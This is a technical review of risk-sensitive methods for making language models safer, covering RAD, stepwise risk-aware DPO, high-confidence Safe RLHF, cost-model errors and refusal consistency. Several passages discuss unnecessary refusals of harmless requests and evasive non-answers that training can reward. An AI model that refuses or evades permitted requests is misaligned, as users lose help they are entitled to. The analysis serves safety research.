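RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), by Chittepu and colleagues, compares the new model's harm scores with those of the model before reinforcement learning. Sort each model's replies from least to most harmful, and let Q_new(q) and Q_ref(q) be the scores at position q, which runs from 0 to 1. Two quantities then describe how the models differ:

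gain = ∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq

loss = ∫ w(q) · max(Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q), 0) dq

The gain adds up the improvements at positions where the new model is safer, and the loss adds up the deteriorations elsewhere. The weights w(q) are never negative and average 1.

These quantities connect dominance to many coherent risk measures at once. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the sorted scores,

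ρ(C) = ∫ w(q) · Q(q) dq,

with weights that never decrease as harm rises. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the worst 10% gives CVaR. From these definitions,

ρ(C_ref) − ρ(C_new) = gain − loss.

If the new model is no worse at any position, the loss is zero for every choice of weights, so no spectral measure can get worse. If the gain for a particular set of weights is also at least κ, the measure with those weights falls by at least κ. Mean plus variance isn't a spectral measure, because it can give the safest replies negative weight.

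#### What the constraint leaves out

RAD requires the gain to be at least κ but does not limit the loss, so the constraint doesn't guarantee dominance. Suppose the reference model's three equally likely replies score −3, 0 and 3, and the new model's score −33, 0 and 6. The gain with equal weights is 30/3 = 10, which meets the κ that Chittepu and colleagues used. The offsetting problem therefore remains, because the most harmful reply has become worse and an extremely safe reply has made up for it.

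With equal weights, the constraint is weaker than a constraint on average harm. The gain is never smaller than the fall in average harm, so any model that lowers the average by 10 meets the constraint. The new model in the example also meets it, though it lowers the average by only 9. Putting the weight on the worst replies reduces the problem, since very safe replies then add nothing to the gain.

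The training gradient has the same gap. Apart from some smoothing, it lowers harm only at positions where the new model is already safer than the reference. Chittepu and colleagues expect the loss to approach zero during training, but they report only the difference between gain and loss. A developer who wants dominance could limit the loss directly.

#### Results

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate rankings for helpfulness and harm. They compared RAD with supervised fine-tuning and with Safe RLHF, which had to keep average harm at −10 or below. The next table shows the share of replies to test prompts that the cost model used in training classified as safe. The last column uses HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. For that column, GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful of two replies. Figures after ± are standard deviations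 over three runs.

| Weights | Safe replies | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| Equal | 92% ± 5 | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| Near the 90th percentile only | 88% ± 10 | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8 |
| Worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% ± 0 | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9 |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5 |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 |
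| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 |

The last four sets of weights all rise gradually toward the most harmful replies. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced 55% safe replies, and every version of RAD beat it easily on HarmBench.

Equal weights did about as well as Safe RLHF, which fits the algebra. The CVaR version produced the most safe replies, but its lead over Safe RLHF on HarmBench is 3.7 points, which is smaller than the variation between runs. Only the power version's lead clearly exceeds this variation, though the exponential version's may too.

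The CVaR version also shows ordinary risk aversion. Compared with Safe RLHF, it lowered harm in the worst 10% of replies but raised average harm, and both differences were more than four times the standard deviation between runs. The choice between the two models therefore depends on how much a developer cares about the worst replies.

The linear version is especially relevant to variance penalties because it penalizes spread without ever ranking a dominated policy first. Its weights are 2q, so its risk measure is the expected score of the more harmful of two random replies. This equals the average score plus the Gini deviation. The deviation has a weight of 1, the largest that respects dominance. In this experiment, the linear version had no clear advantage over Safe RLHF.

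The trained reward model scored the CVaR, linear and single-percentile versions as less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the others as about equal. Neither this comparison nor HarmBench separately measures refusals of harmless requests. Many of the HarmBench ties may be cases where both models refused.

### Measuring risk token by token

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a nested risk measure at every token. It builds on SACPO, which trains a model on preference pairs in two stages, first for helpfulness and then for safety. Both stages use a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more probable relative to a reference model without training a separate reward model.

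In the safety stage, Zhang and colleagues add a correction to the DPO loss. For each recorded reply, it adds up

Φ[log(π_old(z | s) / π_new(z | s))]

over all tokens. Here s is the text so far, z is a possible next token, π_old is the model after the helpfulness stage, and Φ is either CVaR or the entropic measure. If Φ were an ordinary average over the old model's choices, each term would be the KL divergence between the two models at that token. With a risk measure, extreme changes in probability count for more.

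This formula contains no harm score. The derivation shows that, for the optimal policy, the log-ratio equals future harm, up to scaling and a constant. But a model in the middle of training isn't optimal, so the correction mainly controls how far the model drifts from its earlier version, while the model learns about harm from the preference pairs.

The nested measure is by construction time-consistent from one token to the next. The training loss sums one-step risks along a recorded reply instead of nesting them, which avoids the growing caution that nested CVaR can produce over many tokens.

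Zhang and colleagues offer no evidence that time consistency itself improves the model, because none of their baselines applies the same risk measure to whole replies. There is also little reason to expect a large effect for single replies, which are scored only once, at the end.

The comparison with SACPO helps isolate the risk correction, because both methods used the same code and nearly the same settings. Zhang and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 preference pairs and had DeepSeek-R1 judge the replies. They report a better balance of helpfulness and safety than with SACPO or Safe RLHF. The helpfulness test used 129 harmless requests, on which unnecessary refusals should lower the score. They also say Safe RLHF tended to give evasive replies or refusals, while their own models gave long, substantive ones. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing excessive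 refusal, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a refusal rate.

The safety test used 83 prompts, or about ten for each category of harm. Zhang and colleagues found less variation in the scores and took this as a sign that rare severe failures had become less common. But if a model gave a very harmful reply 1% of the time, a test with one reply to each of 83 prompts would include no such reply 43% of the time.

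The experiments also included training Llama-3-8B-Instruct and testing it on R-Judge, a set of 569 recorded interactions. Recall is the share of unsafe interactions that a model labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe interactions that it labels safe.

| Training | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 39.7% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| Stepwise alignment, entropic | 91.0% | 30.8% |
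| Stepwise alignment, CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% |

SACPO made the model more likely to raise false alarms, and the CVaR version reversed this with almost no loss of recall. However, R-Judge tests whether a model recognizes danger in a finished record, not whether it behaves safely or keeps to a consistent plan over several turns of conversation.

### A safety margin around the average

The high-confidence method, in the 2025 paper by Chittepu and colleagues, is easy to mistake for a way of targeting the worst replies, because it limits an upper bound on harm. The bound is on the average, however:

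upper bound = sample average + t · s/√n.

Here s is the sample standard deviation, n is the number of scored replies, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With an allowed error rate of 10%, t is about 1.28 for large samples. The bound includes the standard deviation, but the margin it adds shrinks as n grows, unlike a variance penalty with a fixed λ. If s is 8, the margin is about 1.03 for 100 replies, 0.16 for 4,000 and 0.01 for a million.

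A model can thus pass the final safety test and still produce many harmful replies. Suppose its harm scores follow a normal distribution with an average of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 8. If 4,000 test replies also average −0.2, the upper bound is about −0.04, so the model passes even though about 49% of its replies score above zero.

Training uses the larger weight K described earlier:

K = 4 · t_B/√B + 2 · t_n/√n.

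B is the batch size and n is the number of prompts set aside for the final test. Only the second part shrinks as n grows. With B = 128, K is about 0.50 for n = 4,000 and 0.46 for n = 400,000. At a fixed batch size, the training objective therefore behaves much like a permanent penalty on the standard deviation, even though the final test does not.

The statistical guarantee can be kept without penalizing spread. Chittepu and colleagues describe an alternative bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin depends on the range of possible scores and the sample size. If the cost model has fixed limits, the margin is the same for every policy. Training with this bound would be equivalent to setting a stricter limit on the average score and would remove the incentive to make replies more uniform.

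GPT-4o-mini compared replies to 83 prompts covering eight kinds of harm, considering both harm and helpfulness. It preferred the high-confidence version of Qwen2.5-3B in 35% of cases and Safe RLHF in 20%, and the rest were ties. The experiments do not separately measure refusals of harmless requests.

### Comparing tail objectives with a variance penalty

None of these experiments compares a tail objective with a variance penalty on the same harm scores. The most direct comparisons come from other settings. In *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025), Luo and colleagues compared nine measures of spread and found that maze agents learned the safe route fastest with a penalty on CVaR deviation. The variance penalty was hard to tune in the maze and had much noisier gradient estimates. In Montero and colleagues' medical training, SoftMin did about as well as an explicit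 variance penalty or better, but both acted on differences between criteria.

The language-model experiments on harm differ in several ways that affect any comparison between them:

| Method | How it defines risk | Helpfulness in the main results | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR fine-tuning | Worst replies in a batch | Fluency and variety only | Not measured |
| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning | Worst replies to each prompt | Not measured | Not measured |
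| RAD | Sorted scores over all prompts | Reward model | Not measured |
| Stepwise alignment | Changes in next-token probabilities | 129 harmless requests | Only indirectly |
| High-confidence method | Average and standard deviation over all prompts | Reward model and GPT-4o-mini | Not measured |

The best indirect comparison is between RAD and the high-confidence method. Both teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on similar data and compared the results with Safe RLHF. About 97% to 98% of the high-confidence version's replies were safe, as were 97% of the replies from RAD with CVaR weights. At the strengths used, then, penalizing the standard deviation didn't prevent a high share of safe replies.

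These figures aren't enough to tell which approach is safer. Each team trained its own cost model, so a safe reply in one experiment might not count as safe in the other. The limits on harm also differed. GPT-4o-mini rated the high-confidence model less harmful than Safe RLHF on 49 of 100 test prompts and more harmful on 33, a lead of only 1.8 standard errors. The corresponding test of RAD used adversarial prompts from HarmBench and produced more ties.

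The training algorithm may matter too. RAD uses REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method than the PPO-based one in Safe RLHF. The equal-weight version of RAD is a better control for the effect of targeting the tail, because it uses the same algorithm as the CVaR version. The CVaR version produced 97% safe replies and the equal-weight version 92%, but the equal-weight figure varied by 5 points between runs.

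The shares also combine replies to many prompts, so they can't show whether training removed rare refusals of particular harmful requests. A model could refuse more often overall while losing the few refusals it gave to an unusual jailbreak. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of the same model with each kind of objective, keeping the cost model and KL penalty the same and trying several weights for each objective. They could then compare models with equal average harm and helpfulness, sample many replies to each prompt, and count refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

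## Whether real harm scores meet the conditions for failure

Nobody has run that comparison, but published harm scores give some idea of how likely the failure is. A variance penalty works against a refusal only when the refusal scores more than 1/(2λ) below the average. Whether the failure occurs therefore depends on the gap between the harm scores of refusals and other replies, and on how often the language model refuses each request.

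### From comparisons to harm scores

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, describe the data and training method behind cost models of the Safe RLHF type. They had Alpaca-7B answer about 7,700 questions written to provoke harmful replies, and annotators labeled and ranked some 30,000 answers. The cost model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, C. Its training minimizes the average of

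−log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s · C),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term raises the score of the more harmful reply in a pair relative to the other. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change it, so the first term alone leaves the zero point open. The second term fixes it by pushing safe replies below zero and unsafe ones above. The zero point matters for a limit on average harm but not for the variance.

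The variance depends heavily on the size of a point, which has little to do with damage. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap in scores measures how predictable the annotators' choice is. On a larger version of the dataset, two annotators agreed 61% of the time on which reply was less harmful. If all comparisons were equally hard, each annotator would make the more common choice 73% of the time, which is a gap of one point. A gap of ten points means annotators would almost never choose differently, not that one reply does ten times as much damage.

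Labels also can't conflict for some pairs, because annotators had to rank every safe reply above every unsafe one and, in the smaller version, only one annotator labeled each reply. For such pairs the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the final gap depends on how long training lasts and whether anything limits the size of the scores. Dai and colleagues gave the term that pulls scores toward zero a weight of 0 in their first round and 0.01 in the next two. If that change halved the scores, a λ of 0.1 would have the same effect as 0.05 had before.

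A bounded score avoids part of this problem. If scores span at most R points, no reply can be more than R below the average, so any λ up to 1/(2R) is safe. For a judge that scores from 0 to 1, that limit is 0.5. A cost model's scores have no fixed range, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

The order of scores among safe replies is also unreliable. On held-out data, the cost model of Ji and colleagues put 95.62% of replies on the correct side of zero but ranked only 74.37% of pairs correctly. A variance penalty counts the full difference between a reply at −5 and one at −15, although both are safe and annotators might not agree on which is less harmful.

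### Estimated averages and spreads

Ji and colleagues plotted the harm scores of Alpaca-7B's replies before and after Safe RLHF. Training shifted the distribution toward lower harm, but they give no average or standard deviation. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), which uses the project's public cost model, gives an example score of −4.71, reported with the sign reversed as 4.71 points of harmlessness. Reversing the sign leaves the variance unchanged but puts refusals above the average instead of below it.

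Later experiments report both the average score and the share of replies above zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, these two figures give a rough estimate of the spread. The first two rows below use figures that Peng and colleagues published for models trained with Safe RLHF. The third uses the Safe RLHF baseline of Chittepu and colleagues, with its average assumed to be exactly at the limit of −10. The last column gives the λ at which a reply one standard deviation below the average reaches the turning point.

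| Model | Average | Share above zero | Estimated standard deviation | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | −12.5 | 9% | 9.3 | 0.054 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −6.9 | 23% | 9.3 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −10 | 7% | 6.8 | 0.074 |

These values are small. At λ = 0.1, the turning point for the first model is −17.5, and about 30% of its replies would score below that. Training would make only some of those replies less probable, because a reply must also score more than one standard deviation below the average. For a reply two standard deviations below the average to become less probable, λ must be above 0.072.

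The normal distribution probably overstates the danger, because safe and unsafe replies formed clearly separate groups in the BeaverTails test data. Suppose 91% of the first model's replies are refusals scoring −14.5 and the other 9% are harmful replies scoring 7.7. The average and the share above zero are the same as before, but refusals are only 2 points below the average. They reach the turning point at λ = 0.25 instead of 0.054, and because they are so common, no λ makes them less probable.

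The same scores give a different result for a single request that the model answers 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. The average score for that request is about 5.5, and a refusal scores 20 points below it. Penalizing the variance within the prompt then makes refusals rarer when λ is above 0.056. At λ = 0.1, penalizing the pooled variance would favor refusals on this request, while penalizing the within-prompt variance would remove them.

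The more recent *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) classifies harm by severity in 265,000 question–answer pairs, about half of them safe. The harm was minor in 13.5% of the unsafe pairs, moderate in 72.5% and severe in 14%. Minor harm is short-lived and needs no outside help, while severe harm affects whole groups and calls for a national or international response.

The numbers assigned to these levels are also a choice. If safe replies score 0 and the three levels score 1, 2 and 3, the average is about 1 and safe replies reach the turning point at λ = 0.5. If the levels score 1, 10 and 100, which may be closer to the real differences in damage, the average is 10.7 and the turning point falls to λ = 0.047. The dataset also isn't a sample of what a deployed model would write, because it was built by raising the sampling temperature and selecting dissimilar answers.

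### Errors in the harm model

The calculations so far assume that refusals get low scores. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) report that the Safe RLHF cost model often gives harmless text a high score because it contains words such as "dangerous" or "lock picking". Scores above zero count as unsafe. When a user asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, a reply saying that this wasn't realistic without a lockpick and recommending a locksmith scored 0.80. A reply that refused to help someone access government databases, and called the method dangerous and unethical, scored 0.70.

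Pandit and colleagues also had a Safe RLHF model answer 1,000 prompts. Its cost model marked 94 replies as safe, and human experts agreed on 86. A classifier they trained on safe and unsafe labels marked 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The cost model therefore correctly marked at most 12% of the safe replies.

XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmless questions containing alarming words with harmful ones. On this set, the cost model scored 0.07 out of 1 on the Safe RLHF model's replies and 0.32 on the new model's, while human judgments of the same replies scored 0.89 and 0.92. The cost model accepted only 14 refusals of harmful requests, while the human judges accepted 179.

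These results are hard to reconcile with the 95.62% accuracy in BeaverTails, or with the models of Peng and colleagues, most of whose replies scored below zero. Trigger words may explain individual examples, but a cost model that rates nearly everything unsafe could also have its zero point in the wrong place for these texts. A misplaced zero point would raise every score equally and leave the variance unchanged, whereas an error that depends on the words in a reply would affect it.

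Pandit and colleagues offer a further explanation. A prompt with K replies has K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K safety labels, so the ranking term can outweigh the label term. In their example, one safe reply has a fixed score of −0.9, and annotators consistently rank a second safe reply as slightly worse. With about five replies, the best score for the second reply is +0.1, which counts as unsafe.

The example works only if the first reply's score stays fixed. If both scores can move, the cost model can lower the first score further and keep both below zero. The effect could still occur if something stops scores from falling, such as the term that pulls them toward zero.

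If S is the measured score, C the correct one and e the error, then

Var(S) = Var(C) + Var(e) + 2 Cov(C, e).

Suppose 10% of prompts are about subjects such as locks or chemicals. Every reply in the training data is harmless and should score −10, but trigger words in the answers about these subjects add 12 points, so those answers score 2. The average across all replies is −8.8. An evasive reply that avoids the trigger words scores −10.

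Without a variance penalty, the answer loses 12 more points of reward than the evasion. With a pooled penalty at λ = 0.1, the answer loses 13.7 points and the evasion gains 9.9, a difference of 23.5. The error already gives the model a reason to avoid the subject, and the penalty nearly doubles it, so an answer would have to earn almost twice as much reward for its value to the user to survive training. A refusal that names the danger can get the same added penalty, so a vague change of subject might replace clear refusals as well as useful answers.

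Better labels reduce this problem but don't remove it. The severity classifier of Ji and colleagues assigned the right level 85% of the time, but it identified only 64% of severe cases and 47% of minor ones. Missing severe cases affects a variance penalty most, because the penalty squares deviations from the mean and so gives severe cases the most weight when the classifier catches them.

### How consistently models refuse

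Refusals may be rare enough to be at risk on some requests but not on others, so averages over a whole benchmark aren't enough. Wang and colleagues also ran released models on the safety tasks from their V-REx experiment, each of which comes in several wordings. Those models are no longer the newest, and the correct answer to a task wasn't always a refusal.

| Model | Correct, single wordings | Correct on every wording |
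|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.28% | 26.92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.23% | 18.27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.38% | 5.77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.17% | 6.73% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 65.19% | 0.00% |

The last column makes the models look less reliable than they are on individual wordings. A model that handled each wording correctly 84% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten wordings of a task right only 18% of the time, even though it would typically fail on just one or two of them. If a failure scores 1 and a success 0, GPT-5.2's successes are about 0.16 below its average score, so a penalty on the variance across wordings would discourage further improvement on them only if λ were above 3.2. The threshold is lower for the weaker models, at about 1.4 for Qwen-3-14B.

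Repeated sampling shows more directly whether refusals and harmful replies occur on the same prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports results for 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. For each request, the researchers first generated one reply by always choosing the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 replies at temperature 1. A judge scored the replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

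| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judging errors could account for some of these cases. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if the model never wrote a harmful one. But the error rate on Olmo's replies can't be much above one in 50,000, or the judge would have flagged replies to more requests. Unless the judge is much less accurate on the other models' replies, most of their flagged replies are probably harmful.

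Harmful replies are rare on most of these requests, which is the case a variance penalty suits best, but they would hardly ever appear in training. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, less than 0.1% of eight-reply groups contain one. In nearly all groups, every reply is safe, so the penalty can act only on differences among safe replies.

Importance sampling could help when harmful replies are rare. In one study, researchers altered a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each reply by how probable it was under the original model relative to the unsafe one. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. They used the method for testing, but the same weights could in principle correct gradient estimates during training.

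Larsen gives evidence of the opposite case, in which refusals are the exception. The next table shows three unstable requests from that experiment, each sampled 20 times, and the overall results for Llama 3.1 8B. A refusal scores 0, a partial answer 0.5 and full compliance 1. The λ values are calculated from these scores.

| Request | Refuse / partial / comply | Average | Refusals reach the turning point | Refusals become rarer |
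|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted content | 2 / 11 / 7 | 0.63 | λ = 0.80 | λ above 2.1 |
| Harmful instructions | 3 / 9 / 8 | 0.63 | λ = 0.80 | λ above 2.3 |
| Copyrighted passage | 10 / 7 / 3 | 0.33 | λ = 1.54 | never |
| All 876 requests | 83.1% / 10.9% / 5.9% | 0.11 | λ = 4.4 | never |

A penalty on pooled variance is therefore unlikely to reduce this model's refusals, but a penalty within each prompt could stop it from refusing the first two requests. If a cost model scored refusal and compliance 20 points apart, the limit would fall from 2.1 to about 0.11.

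Requests like the first two are a non-negligible minority. Across four models, Larsen found at least one compliant reply for 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and request. For half of these 454, or about 6% of all combinations, a user could expect compliance within about two attempts, which implies that the model complied roughly half the time or more. In some of these cases, the model may never refuse, which would leave no refusals for training to remove.

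The 112 copyright requests caused much of the instability. They had a compliance rate of 45.9%, and nearly 90% of them were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. A within-prompt penalty would therefore remove refusals mostly on borderline subjects, where a developer may care less about losing them, but it could also remove refusals of the occasional request for harmful instructions.

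The judge adds more noise for some models than for others. It gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical replies from Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.4% for Llama. Using only replies on which two judges agreed lowered the share of requests with mixed labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. A developer who measured variance with a single judge would penalize the model for some of the judge's inconsistency.

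### Low variance and slow learning

The variance of harm scores also affects how fast a model can learn to be safer. Suppose the harm score is 1 when the model complies and 0 when it doesn't, and a single parameter θ controls the compliance rate, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of average harm with respect to θ is then p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the harm score. It is 0.25 when the model complies half the time and about 0.01 when it complies 99% of the time. The gradient is therefore close to zero for a model that almost always complies, even though that model has the most room to improve.

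In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind for language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average within-prompt variance of the reward at the start of training. All else equal, dividing V by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. When V is small, the gradient starts out small, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly. The result holds however accurately the reward model ranks replies, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards and not on the gaps between them, which determine the variance.

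They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, using a separate high-quality reward model in place of human judgment. One of the training rewards ranked every pair correctly but had artificially small gaps between scores, with a variance of 0.11 compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models. It improved the language model much more slowly than the less accurate ones did. Across these few rewards, variance correlated with improvement after one pass through the data at 0.98 when improvement was measured by the training reward, and at 0.83 when it was measured by the high-quality reward model. High variance did not guarantee a good result, since training with an inaccurate reward model could raise that model's scores quickly without making replies better.

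Razin and colleagues first put all the rewards on a common scale, so the differences in variance don't just reflect differences in scale. A developer can largely undo a change of scale by adjusting the other weights and the learning rate, but those adjustments don't help when the replies themselves have become uniform.

They didn't study variance penalties, but their result suggests a further risk. A penalty that makes harm scores more uniform also weakens the signal for lowering them, though this is an inference, not an experimental finding. In the earlier yes-or-no example with a KL penalty, λ = 2 raised the model's compliance from 80% to 99.8%. That reduces p(1 − p) from 0.16 to 0.002, so the gradient of average harm becomes 80 times smaller. If the developer then noticed the problem and set λ to zero, training would have the right objective but only a weak signal for reducing harm.

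Group-based training would have a similar problem. When the model complies 80% of the time, 83% of groups of eight replies include at least one refusal. At 99.8% compliance, only 1.6% do. Standardizing the scores, as GRPO does, amplifies small differences but can't create one when all eight replies comply. Helpfulness scores would still vary within those groups, so they would determine most of what the model learned next.

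Uniform harm scores are harmless if the model has become uniformly safe, because it then has little left to learn about harm. But the variance is also close to zero if the model has stopped refusing harmful requests, so a developer who monitors only the variance can't distinguish the two cases.
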